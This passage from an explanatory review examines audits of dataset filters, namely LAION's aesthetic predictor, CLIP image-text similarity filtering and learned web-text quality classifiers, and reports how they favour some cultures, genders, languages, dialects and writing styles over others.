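| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |

Every image that LAP scores at 6.5 or higher is by a western or Japanese artist, and none comes from the African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections. Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, meaning that LAP's scores reflect white, western taste.

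Most of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which Taylor and colleagues also mention. Flat pictures score higher than photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative art does as badly as Egyptian art, with one image in 37,709 reaching a threshold of 6.5. Greek and Roman art, which European academies taught for centuries as the model of beauty, has the lowest median of any department. Islamic art does better than both at a threshold of 6. LAP scores the museum's photograph of a vase rather than the vase itself, and museums usually photograph a vase alone against a plain background.

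Flatness doesn't explain everything. The Met's Asian Art department also holds Chinese, Korean and Indian paintings, and none of them scores 6.5 or higher. A cultural bias is plausible given who rated the training images. Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on dpchallenge.com, the contest site that most of LAP's training images come from. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

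Taylor and colleagues attribute the Japanese prints' high scores to a long western fascination with "eastern" art. That may be right, but the same explanation would cover any non-western art that scored well, so the scores can't disprove it. A better test would compare similar works, such as Chinese landscape scrolls and European landscape paintings. The audit gives scores by department and breaks down only the top 177 images by medium, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

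The departments are an imperfect guide to culture. Taylor and colleagues note that grouping Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania together is a legacy of the colonial category of "primitive art", and that their analysis inherits it.

### WikiArt: Paris streets and Picasso

WikiArt's 81,444 images, mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, allow a comparison among paintings. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that score 6.5 or higher.

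| | Images | Median score | Score 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | | |
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 (11.7%) |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 (4.9%) |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| **Style** | | | |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 (5.9%) |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 (4.9%) |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 (0.5%) |
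| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |
| **Artist** | | | |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 (97%) |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 (99%) |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard, French painters of city streets, influenced modern art far less than Picasso and Dalí did. The aesthetic predictor scores 208 of Cortès's 214 works at 6.5 or higher, but only one of Picasso's 762.

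These two painters also distort the figures for cityscapes. They have 384 images in WikiArt, less than 0.5% of the collection, but account for about 16% of all images that score 6.5 or higher. If WikiArt lists all their work as cityscapes, the pass rate for everyone else's cityscapes is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. So LAP's high scores go less to cityscapes in general than to the kind of street scene these two painted repeatedly.

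The contrast with Picasso depends heavily on the threshold. Stable Diffusion's developers used a cutoff of 5 for the first version, and more than half of the images by Picasso, Dalí and Andy Warhol score above that. About half of the abstract paintings, or slightly fewer, would also pass. The Met's objects would do much worse, with a median score below 5 in 15 of the 19 departments. A developer who sets the threshold at 5 would keep most Picassos and lose most photographs of pottery and armour, while one who fine-tunes only on images above 6.5 would lose nearly all of both.

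### Does LAP measure photorealism?

Taylor and colleagues argue that LAP is less a general measure of quality than "a measure of photorealism". They have good reason to think so, since most of LAP's training images are photographs and it gives abstract art low scores.

The paper's own figures don't fit the photorealism label well. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, although they look less like photographs. Among the Met images that reach 6.5, woodblock prints, with their outlines and flat areas of colour, outnumber photographs four to one. If LAP measured photorealism, photographs should score highest, but 8% of the Met's Photographs department scores 6 or more, compared with 21% of European Paintings. This isn't a clean test, because many of the photographs are old and faded, which may lower their scores. Dalí's scores are harder to explain away.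 He painted impossible scenes with almost photographic precision, but none of his 479 images reaches 6.5.

Baidu's team rejected LAP for overrating AI-generated pictures. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* says LAP also gives disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. If LAP measured photorealism, that might well explain the high scores for snapshots, but not those for anime.

The evidence for this is thin because the team picked a small set of images to illustrate the problem and compared LAP's score for each one with its scores across Baidu's internal dataset. The team's explanation is also incomplete. It blames LAP's training data, which it traces to communities that make AI-generated pictures, but those communities supplied only about a third of the images, and most of the rest are contest photographs. Still, even a few very high scores for anime pictures are hard to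 reconcile with the idea that LAP measures photorealism.

Whether a score is "disproportionately high" also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. For its benchmark, Baidu recruited people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, many from Chinese institutions such as the Central Academy of Fine Arts, and kept only those who passed a test of aesthetic judgment. About 49% of the benchmark's images are photographs and 23% are illustrations or anime. Two newer scorers, ArtiMuse (rank correlation 0.43) and UniPercept (0.45), matched these raters better than LAP did, but the Baidu team found biases in them too. Both gave their highest scores to black-and-white photographs, and ArtiMuse also rated amateur pictures of people dancing in parks highly.

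The images LAP scores highest seem to share subject matter. Taylor and colleagues looked at 97 images drawn at random from different score ranges in the three collections. All 27 with scores of 6.5 or more showed landscapes or nature (11), cities (9) or people (7). Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects and seven were abstract. This would also fit Baidu's examples, since anime and snapshots usually show people.

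Subject matter can't fully explain the scores either, because Cortès's streets score much higher than other painters' streets. "Picturesque" may be a better word than "photorealistic" for what LAP scores highly, which is recognisable people and places, attractively presented, in almost any medium. That is a guess from a few dozen images and some tables of medians, but the difference matters in practice because someone who used LAP to collect photorealistic pictures would also collect many works by Hokusai.

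## What the image-text similarity filter keeps and discards

LAP scored only pairs that had already passed the similarity filter, which discards far more than LAP does. The similarity filter also seems more neutral, because it scores how well a caption fits a picture rather than how attractive the picture is. Hong and colleagues tested whether it is neutral by measuring which kinds of images and captions pass.

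### The CommonPool audit

One audit of CommonPool, the raw collection behind the DataComp benchmark, used its smallest version, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. The audit scored every pair with CLIP's ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs, using a threshold of 0.243. It then calculated each group's pass rate, the share of that group's pairs that the filter kept. If belonging to a group made no difference, its pass rate would be about 0.30.

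CommonPool doesn't record who appears in a picture or who wrote its caption. Hong and colleagues inferred these attributes from the captions, images and web addresses, and each method has its own errors.

| Attribute | How the team inferred it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity named in the caption | search for a fixed list of words | words have other meanings, and most captions of people don't name an identity |
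| Gender and age of a face | Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 images | only two genders, and higher error rates for some groups |
| Gender and race of a face | closest matches in CLIP's embedding space among 597 people in the Chicago Face Database | weak on some groups, and relies on the model under audit |
| Language | the software library langdetect, on 100,000 captions | often wrong on very short texts |
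| Country | the web address's country ending, or the location of the server | many sites use servers abroad |
| Type of website | categories from the internet company Cloudflare, for 100,000 sites | broad, overlapping categories |

The people in the Chicago Face Database reported their own gender and race. For each face from the web, Hong and colleagues computed a CLIP embedding, found the seven closest faces in the database, and assigned the gender most of them had. For race they used the closest five. On 160 held-out database faces, the method got gender right every time and race right 90.6% of the time, though race accuracy was only 65% for Latino women. Accuracy on ordinary web photographs is probably lower, because the test faces came from the same collection as the reference faces. The method groups faces by where CLIP places them, which is relevant because CLIP is also the filter.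 Hong and colleagues don't present it as a way to find out anyone's race.

Random labelling mistakes would mix the groups and make the measured gaps too small. Systematic mistakes could push a gap in either direction.

Nobody appears to have replicated the audit directly, and an exact replication is no longer possible because CommonPool is a list of links, many of which no longer work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent wrote its own filters. The researchers could recover only 8.77 million of the same 12.8 million pairs. They still used the top-30% rule as their baseline, so the filter that Hong's team audited is still standard.

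Newer audits examine related questions. Taylor and colleagues audited LAP in January 2026. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people in a dataset that had already passed through a similarity filter, so it covers those who remained but not the original pool. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) covers text filters. The closest to a follow-up is *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests the similarity score itself by changing single words in captions.

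### Identity words in captions

For identity terms, Hong and colleagues reused the word list from Dodge and colleagues' audit of web text. They dropped "white" and "black" after reading examples, because the captions overwhelmingly described clothes. This makes it more likely that the LAP audit's figure for "white" also partly reflects captions about dresses.

Pass rates for the remaining words range from about 0.7 down to about 0.3, with the lowest for "gay", "Christian", "Latino" and its variants, "transgender", "lesbian" and "homosexual". Because these words are English, the pass rate for English captions, 0.48, is a fairer comparison than the overall rate of 0.30. Captions that mention women pass more often than English captions overall, at 0.61, while captions with most of the LGBTQ+ words pass less often.

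Hong's team emphasises the LGBTQ+ result and notes that CLIP produces it even though nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive text. Hostility to sexual minorities in CLIP's training data can't be the whole explanation, because "Christian" is in the same low group. Perhaps CLIP can match "woman" or "dress" to something in the image, while "gay" and "Christian" usually describe something a photograph doesn't show. "Christian" is also a first name and part of the names of two fashion brands. This is a guess, and checking it would require reading the rejected captions. Captions with LGBTQ+ words also did worse than chance under LAP, so a developer who applies both filters probably cuts them at both stages.

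The team also looked at pairs of identity words. Captions that combine an Asian and a female term pass at a rate of 0.60, against 0.48 for an Asian and a male term. For Latino terms the rates are 0.41 and 0.36. European terms go the other way, with 0.68 for women and 0.73 for men. Hong and colleagues connect the first two results to a long history of sexualised images of Asian and Latina women, though they didn't check whether the images that passed were sexualised. Some combinations are very rare. The team reported any with at least ten captions, so the low rate of 0.17 for "Asian" with "Christian" could be two captions out of twelve.

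Captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" pass the filter more often when they also contain a female term, while those containing "technology", "career", "person" or "Texas" pass more often with a male term. The pass rates differ by 0.1 to 0.2. These words fit familiar stereotypes, but they are only the ones with the widest gaps among the common words compared, and a word needed just 100 captions to be included. If a word had 100 captions, split evenly between female and male terms, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.1 or more about a third of the time, so the least common words on the list may be there by chance.

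### Faces and exclusion amplification

Rekognition found exactly one face in about 11,000 of the 100,000 images. The published gender comparison covers 7,480 of them, 4,390 labelled male and 3,090 labelled female, so there were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering. After filtering, there were 63.9% more male faces than female ones.

These two percentages are enough to compare the pass rates. If M and F are the numbers of male and female faces before filtering, and p_M and p_F their pass rates, then the ratio after filtering is

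(M × p_M) / (F × p_F) = (M / F) × (p_M / p_F)

so

p_M / p_F = 1.639 / 1.421 ≈ 1.15

Hong and colleagues report that a male face was about 15% more likely to pass the filter than a female one, a gap of about 3.8 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the pass rate for female faces was close to 25%. Pass rates of 24.6% for female faces and 28.4% for male faces, or about 760 female and 1,246 male faces passing, reproduce all the published numbers.

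Groups that are already rare in the pool pass the filter at lower rates than common ones and so become rarer still, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. Women fall from 41% of the labelled faces to 38%, a smaller change than the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% might suggest.

With this many faces, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The nearest-neighbour labels give a smaller gap, 24.9% against 27.6%, which would arise by chance about one time in forty. They cover fewer faces because they include only those whose seven closest matches agreed on gender. The two methods agreed on 95.4% of these faces, so the second result supports the labels more than it adds independent evidence about the filter.

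The gap also depends on age.

| Imputed age | Female faces | Pass rate | Male faces | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 203 | 0.28 | 105 | 0.23 |
| 10–19 | 624 | 0.24 | 379 | 0.23 |
| 40–49 | 348 | 0.20 | 799 | 0.28 |
| 50–59 | 243 | 0.24 | 737 | 0.28 |
| 60–69 | 54 | 0.22 | 290 | 0.28 |

Women over 40 are rarer than men of the same age and pass the filter less often. Under 20, boys are rarer than girls and pass less often, which Hong and colleagues take as more evidence of exclusion amplification. The evidence is much stronger for older women. The gap among people in their forties is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps among the under-20s are small enough to be noise, and the rate for women in their sixties is based on about a dozen images that passed.

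Race doesn't fit the pattern. The nearest-neighbour method classified 66.8% of the faces as white, yet white faces passed less often than Latino and Black faces, which were much rarer. Asian faces passed least often. Black men had a pass rate of 0.35, above the average for the whole pool, and Black women had a rate of 0.29. Exclusion amplification describes gender and, as the next results show, language, but it isn't a general law of similarity filters.

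### Language and country

The largest gap in the audit is between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. The overall pass rate was 30%, so captions in other languages must have passed at about 20% on average. As a result, English makes up about 57% of the filtered data. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and some languages had rates close to zero.

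Languages with more captions in the pool have higher pass rates, but rarity itself may have little to do with that. CLIP's training data probably also contained more text in the languages that are common on the web, and languages that share an alphabet and many words with English have an advantage too. The language labels are also rough. At least 1,000 of the 100,000 captions are labeled Catalan, which looks high for a language with about ten million speakers. The software may have mislabeled short product names as Catalan.

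Hong and colleagues conclude that LAION-2B-multi, the non-English part of LAION-5B, must also lean towards Western languages. This may be true, but their audit isn't direct evidence for it, because they scored every caption with OpenAI's English CLIP, whereas LAION scored its non-English captions with a separate multilingual model and a lower threshold.

Most of the country-code domains with the highest pass rates belong to Western countries, while most of those with the lowest belong to non-Western ones. But when the team grouped about 770,000 image-text pairs by the location of the website's server, India had the highest pass rate, at 0.43, and Japan had the lowest, at 0.10. Neither country is Western, and the obvious difference between them is how much of their web is in English.

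The team therefore repeated the geographic comparisons on English captions alone. The Western advantage became much smaller and disappeared on some measures, and some non-Western regions now had high pass rates. Most of the apparent advantage for Western countries is an advantage for English captions. If a developer filters all languages together, the resulting dataset is still more Western than the pool.

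### Stock photos, news and worksheets

Among websites with at least 10,000 pairs, the twenty with the highest pass rates range from about 60% to 85%. Many are stock-photo agencies, including Shutterstock, Bigstock and 123RF, and others are online shops. Stock-photo sites as a category have a pass rate of about 65%, twenty percentage points above the next category, while social networks have a pass rate of about 15%. Buyers find stock photos by searching, so sellers have a financial reason to describe exactly what each picture shows, which users of social networks lack.

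Pinterest supplies many of CommonPool's images but isn't among the sites with high pass rates under the similarity filter. LAP, by contrast, roughly tripled Pinterest's share of LAION's images at a score of 6. Pinterest users choose attractive pictures but don't necessarily describe them, so the order and strictness of the two filters can substantially change where the final images come from.

One of the top sites, Teachers Pay Teachers, sells teacher-made worksheets. CLIP can read printed words to some extent, which may explain why a worksheet with its title across the top matches its caption so well. Like the stock photographs, the worksheets are for sale, and the filter favours them because their sellers labelled them carefully.

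Well-known news sites from the United States and Britain also do well. In Hong and colleagues' list of popular news sites, the best have pass rates from 0.5 to 0.8, and the worst, many of them non-Western, from 0 to 0.3. *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI at the time, is far above average. The result holds only for that list, since Cloudflare's much broader "News & Media" category had a below-average pass rate.

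An image and its caption can match well and still be offensive. DataComp's developers had already removed some sexual text from the pool, but Hong's team found 211 sexually explicit captions among pairs from adult and violent websites. The similarity filter kept 11 of them, or about 5%, compared with 48% of English captions in general.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared alt-text in LAION-400M with alt-text in the larger LAION-2B-en. They used software that flags hateful, targeted or aggressive text, and found nearly 12% more of it in the larger dataset. They suggest that LAION may have used a lower similarity threshold there, or drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl to reach the larger size, but they didn't separate the two explanations. The software also makes mistakes, such as giving a headline about government spending on immigrants a 90% probability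 of being hateful.

### Is it the captions or CLIP?

The main objection to reading these pass rates as bias is that alt-text quality may differ between images of different groups. If pictures of women more often have useless captions, a fair filter would still discard more pictures of women.

A small difference in captions would be enough to produce the gap between the male and female pass rates in the audit. Suppose that descriptive captions pass half the time and useless ones one time in ten, regardless of who is in the picture. A group whose captions are descriptive 46% of the time would then have a pass rate of 28.4%, the male rate, and a group at 36.5% would have a pass rate of 24.6%, the female rate. Such a difference could arise because news sites usually name the politician or athlete in a photograph, while a clothing shop may label its model with a product code.

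Hong and colleagues write that their pass rates show what the filter did to CommonPool, not that CLIP will always exclude a given group. They raise the possibility that some groups' pictures may come from websites with established alt-text practices, but they had no feasible way to check this across the whole pool, and they leave the causal question to later work. Their English-only check helps in interpreting the geographic results, but it controls for the language of captions, not their quality, and it doesn't cover the results on faces.

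They also argue that the gaps matter whatever their cause, because developers train models on the filtered data either way. The effect on the data is the same, but the fix depends on the cause. Better captions would close a gap that comes from alt-text, but closing one that comes from CLIP would require replacing the scorer or using it differently.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of caption wording by keeping the picture the same and controlling the caption. They took photographs with one main object and wrote simple captions like "There is a bed". Then they added one adjective and scored the pair again with CLIPScore, which is CLIP's cosine similarity multiplied by a constant. Adding "African" lowered the typical score by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. Three people checked each of 480 pairs of items from the study, and in 97.3% of cases most of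 them found both versions acceptable.

A 7% drop in score is large relative to the narrow range of CLIP scores. A pair that scores 0.300 on ViT-B/32, at the edge of the top 20% of DataComp's pool, would fall to 0.279, just outside the top 30%.

Many of the photographs of beds show homes in rich countries, so "American bed" may describe them better than "African bed", even if people are too polite or indifferent to object to either. Agarwal and colleagues reply that neither adjective has any basis in the picture, so a fair scorer should penalise both equally. They have better evidence from 732 captions that people wrote for real photographs and that already contained such words. Captions with "African" still scored about 5% lower than matched versions with "American" or "European". The writers had chosen the word for that picture, so it's harder to blame the lower score on a poor fit.

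The researchers also found that the word "expensive" lowered scores by about 6% and "cheap" raised them by 2%, so not all of CLIP's quirks involve identity. Pictures of people scored consistently lower than pictures of animals or vehicles, which may be why both male and female faces passed the filter less often than the average CommonPool image.

*Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), an older study that also avoids alt-text, used CLIP to score photographs of household objects from families with different incomes against the objects' names. Scores rose with income, with a rank correlation of 0.35, and about 75% of the photographs from the poorest group scored below 0.25. DataComp's top-30% cutoff for the same CLIP version is 0.281, so at least three-quarters of those photographs would fail it. Longer captions might have scored better, so this comparison doesn't predict how many a filter would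 discard. But poor alt-text can't explain the link with income, because the researchers supplied the labels themselves.

Alt-text quality probably explains part of the gaps in CommonPool, but not all of them. For race, region and income, there is good evidence that CLIP scores some accurate pairs lower than others. For gender, the evidence here is not enough to tell how much of the gap is due to the captions.

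### Why CLIP favours data like its own

CLIP's text network learned to embed the kinds of caption that were common in its training data. Captions in languages or on subjects that were rare in that data end up in parts of the embedding space that training did little to organise. Their cosine similarity with the picture is therefore usually low, even when the description is perfect. For example, a Japanese museum's detailed, exact description of a tea bowl might score lower than a shop's caption that reads "blue bowl".

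A similarity filter's score therefore combines how well a caption fits its picture with how much the pair resembles CLIP's training data. *CuRe* (2025) similarly argues that scorers like CLIP can connect a cultural object to its region only if they saw enough examples of the two together. *Sieve* (2024) points out that because CLIP learned from noisy web captions, it also lets some bad pairs through and rejects some good ones.

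OpenAI selected CLIP's training data using search terms taken mainly from English Wikipedia. It allowed at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term, as *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes. This cap kept popular subjects from crowding out others, but it did not help subjects missing from the list of terms.

OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, so outsiders can't check how many came from stock-photo sites. The audit's clearest result about websites therefore has two possible explanations. Shutterstock's captions may pass because they are good, or because CLIP was trained on similar captions and so scores them highly, and both are probably true to some degree.

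OpenAI's 2021 *Model Card* for CLIP, which covers the model's uses and limits, states that the training pairs represent the people and societies most connected to the internet, which skew towards "more developed nations, and younger, male users". It puts any deployed use of the model, commercial or not, out of scope, and recommends against even image search in a constrained setting without thorough testing for that setting.

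Whether filtering a training set counts as deployment is debatable. LAION and the DataComp team are research groups, and OpenAI intended CLIP for researchers, but companies built products on the data that CLIP selected. The model card's advice on language is easier to apply. OpenAI recommends limiting CLIP to English because it did not train or test the model for other languages. In Hong's sample of CommonPool, nearly two-thirds of the captions that CLIP scored were not in English.

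## What learned quality filters do to web text

Developers of language models also filter Common Crawl. They usually call the score "quality", which sounds less personal than "taste", but audits of these filters raise the same question of whose judgment the score reflects.

### Two ways to make a quality classifier

The older way is to choose some trusted sources and train a classifier to recognise text that resembles them, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. For good text they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of e-books, and OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For ordinary text they took 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier turns a document into a list x of counts of words and short phrases, and computes

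P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Like LAP, it applies a single list of weights, w, to every document. It told the two kinds of text apart 91.7% of the time.

Reddit users act as raters here without having been asked to. OpenWebText follows the method used to build the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. OpenAI collected that data from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

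The newer method is closer to how LAION made LAP. *FineWeb-Edu* is the educational part of FineWeb, a large English web corpus. According to the technical report *EngGPT2* (2026), FineWeb-Edu's developers had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those scores and kept the pages it scored 3 or more, which removed about 92% of FineWeb. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) explain in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* that the small model is a linear regression on top of an embedding, so it has the same design as LAP.

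*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a quality filter that follows the FineWeb-Edu recipe but was trained on text that people, rather than a model, had annotated for its suitability for primary and grade school.

### School newspapers

Most web pages don't say who wrote them, which makes it hard to find out whose writing a filter discards. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matching each school to census data for its area.

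Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in areas with more graduates and more expensive homes, and lower in rural areas. Each effect is modest. A regression covering 968 schools predicts a score about 11 percentage points higher for a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have a degree than for one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

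Subject matter seems to make a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools explains only 14% of the variation between them and doesn't control for subject, so part of the urban advantage may come from what students there write about.

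The team then compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They varied far more with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored almost 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

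These results fit the way the filter works. A classifier that counts words can detect the subjects and tone of newspapers and encyclopedias, but not whether a text's facts are correct or its arguments are sound.

### Websites whose owners describe themselves

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's occupation, interests and location from it, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Four of the filters were classifiers like GPT-3's that differed only in their examples of good text.

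The table shows two of the occupations each classifier favoured most and two of those it favoured least. Each percentage is the share of an occupation's pages that scored in the top or bottom tenth of all pages. If occupation made no difference, every percentage would be 10%.

| Examples of good text | In the top tenth | In the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
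| Pages linked from Reddit | game developer 43%, game designer 39% | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

A quality filter's scores reflect the examples it was trained on. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit gives high scores to pages from people who make games, while one trained on Wikipedia favors pages from opera singers and prizewinners. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters partly select for subject. Pages from less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the relationship is weak.

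Some of this filtering may be reasonable. Home inspectors' websites are probably full of short, similar sales pages that few developers would miss. Filtering out quilters' websites is harder to justify. Lucy and colleagues also point out that being left out isn't always a loss, since some people would rather not have their writing used for training.

A filter's results depend on its method as well as its sources. The team also tested a small language model, trained on Wikipedia, that scores a page by how predictable its text is. Its ranking of topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's ranking.

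English-language filters produced the largest geographic gaps. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a looser English check. Some of the removed pages contained paragraphs in a second language, and others had foreign names that led the software to misclassify them. Language also accounted for most of the Western advantage in CommonPool.

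### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 newer filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many African Americans speak. They took web documents that a dialect classifier had labelled AAL with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that it had labelled White Mainstream English with the same confidence. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. (The 16 apparently include one method, QuRating, four times, once for each of its criteria.)

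Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is mostly in mainstream English. Subject matter may explain this, since Lucy and colleagues found that their Wikipedia classifier favoured pages about music, and many of the web documents labelled AAL contain hip hop lyrics.

Deas and colleagues compare standardised average scores, which show the direction of each filter's preference but not how many documents a developer would lose. Their counts for whole datasets give a better idea of the size of the effect. About 0.03% of documents in FineWeb carry the AAL label, against 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter cut the share of AAL-labelled documents to roughly a thirtieth.

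The AAL label is a weak point, however. Three AAL speakers read a sample of labelled documents from another web corpus, C4, and found features of AAL in only 31% of those with an AAL probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the documents in the filter test were similar, some of the filters were partly penalising spam. The mainstream documents were also about 54% longer on average, and at least the older filters give longer texts higher scores.

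A second test avoids most of the labelling problem by using transcripts of recorded conversations between AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above both song lyrics and tweets, even though they were much shorter than the lyrics. The test had no matching set of mainstream conversations, so it can't show whether the filters score everyday AAL lower than everyday mainstream English.

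The three annotators agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text, very little on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce, and not at all on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Recruiting raters from the community that a filter excludes would bring in other judgments, but it wouldn't produce a single shared standard.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

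The audits above compare different documents, so subject, length and style are hard to separate. To isolate style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

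FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for the other two classifiers rose by about 0.4. According to the paper's abstract, about 7% of pages rose from below FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 to meet it. The body gives 6%, and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of pages. If every website adopted Wikipedia's style, a dataset filtered this way would grow by about three-quarters without any new information.

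Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested, from science to books and literature. They warn that people who want to plant text in training data could use the same method.

The classifier may be partly right, because a page with a clear opening and orderly paragraphs can be easier to learn from, and Qwen's instructions don't guarantee that it added nothing. To check, the researchers asked master's students to score 100 pages by the same criteria as Llama. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower, which suggests that Llama's scores tend to be too high.

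The size of that gap is uncertain because of how the researchers chose the pages. They started with those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then took an equal number at each score Llama gave. High scores are rare on the web, so this sample probably contains a larger share of pages that Llama overrated than the web does.

### Portuguese and Arabic

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained only on English pages. Almeida and colleagues tested it against educational-value scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o had given to 10,000 Portuguese pages. At the usual threshold of 3, its precision was 0.45 and its recall was 0.50, for a combined F1 score of 0.48.

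The English classifier probably performed worse than these mediocre numbers suggest. They appear to be averages over educational and non-educational pages. If so, a filter that rejected every page would score almost the same, because roughly nine in ten pages in the team's corpus are non-educational. It would find all of the non-educational pages and none of the educational ones, for an average recall of 0.50. The classifier may therefore have discarded nearly all the good Portuguese pages.

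The team built a replacement by translating FineWeb-Edu's instructions into Portuguese, having GPT-4o score 110,000 pages, and training on embeddings from a Portuguese language model. The replacement had an F1 score of 0.77. GPT-4o supplied both its training scores and the correct answers in the test, which gave it an advantage, but that can't account for most of the gap. Almeida and colleagues also found that asking a model to rate "quality" in general gave inconsistent scores, so they asked about narrower properties such as educational value.

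Two Arabic teams also built their own classifiers. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B score 100,000 Arabic pages. They first tested the instructions in English and Arabic on the same 10,000 pages, and the Arabic version produced lower scores. They chose the English version because the model followed it better.

*Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes using a Qwen model to score a million pages for Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar. Dropping pages with scores of 0 or 1 removed about 20% of the data, compared with the 92% that FineWeb-Edu's threshold removes. Arabic makes up only about 0.5% of the web, so developers of Arabic models can't be as selective. The paper also gives an example of a simpler English rule failing on Arabic. C4's developers kept only pages with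 at least three paragraphs of 200 characters or more, which would have excluded a well-written Arabic article that had only one.

### When the rater is another model

The main difficulty in both text and image audits is telling a scorer's bias from real differences in what it scores. Home inspectors may write worse pages, just as some groups' photographs may have worse captions. Image audits mostly examine who appears in a picture, while text audits examine who wrote the page, and writers sometimes say who they are. Lucy and colleagues could link 63% of websites to a country from how their owners described themselves, while country endings in web addresses would have covered about 10%. Those endings can also mislead. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a set of labels for auditing FineWeb by region, relies on web addresses, and its developers caution against reading the labels as the writers' locations.

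The two filters differ more in who rated their training data. Taylor and colleagues could at least partly trace the people who rated LAP's training images, whereas a language model following written instructions rated FineWeb-Edu's pages. This makes some things easier to check, because anyone with the model and the instructions can have it score new pages or reword the instructions and see what changes, which nobody can do with the people who voted on photographs in the 2000s.

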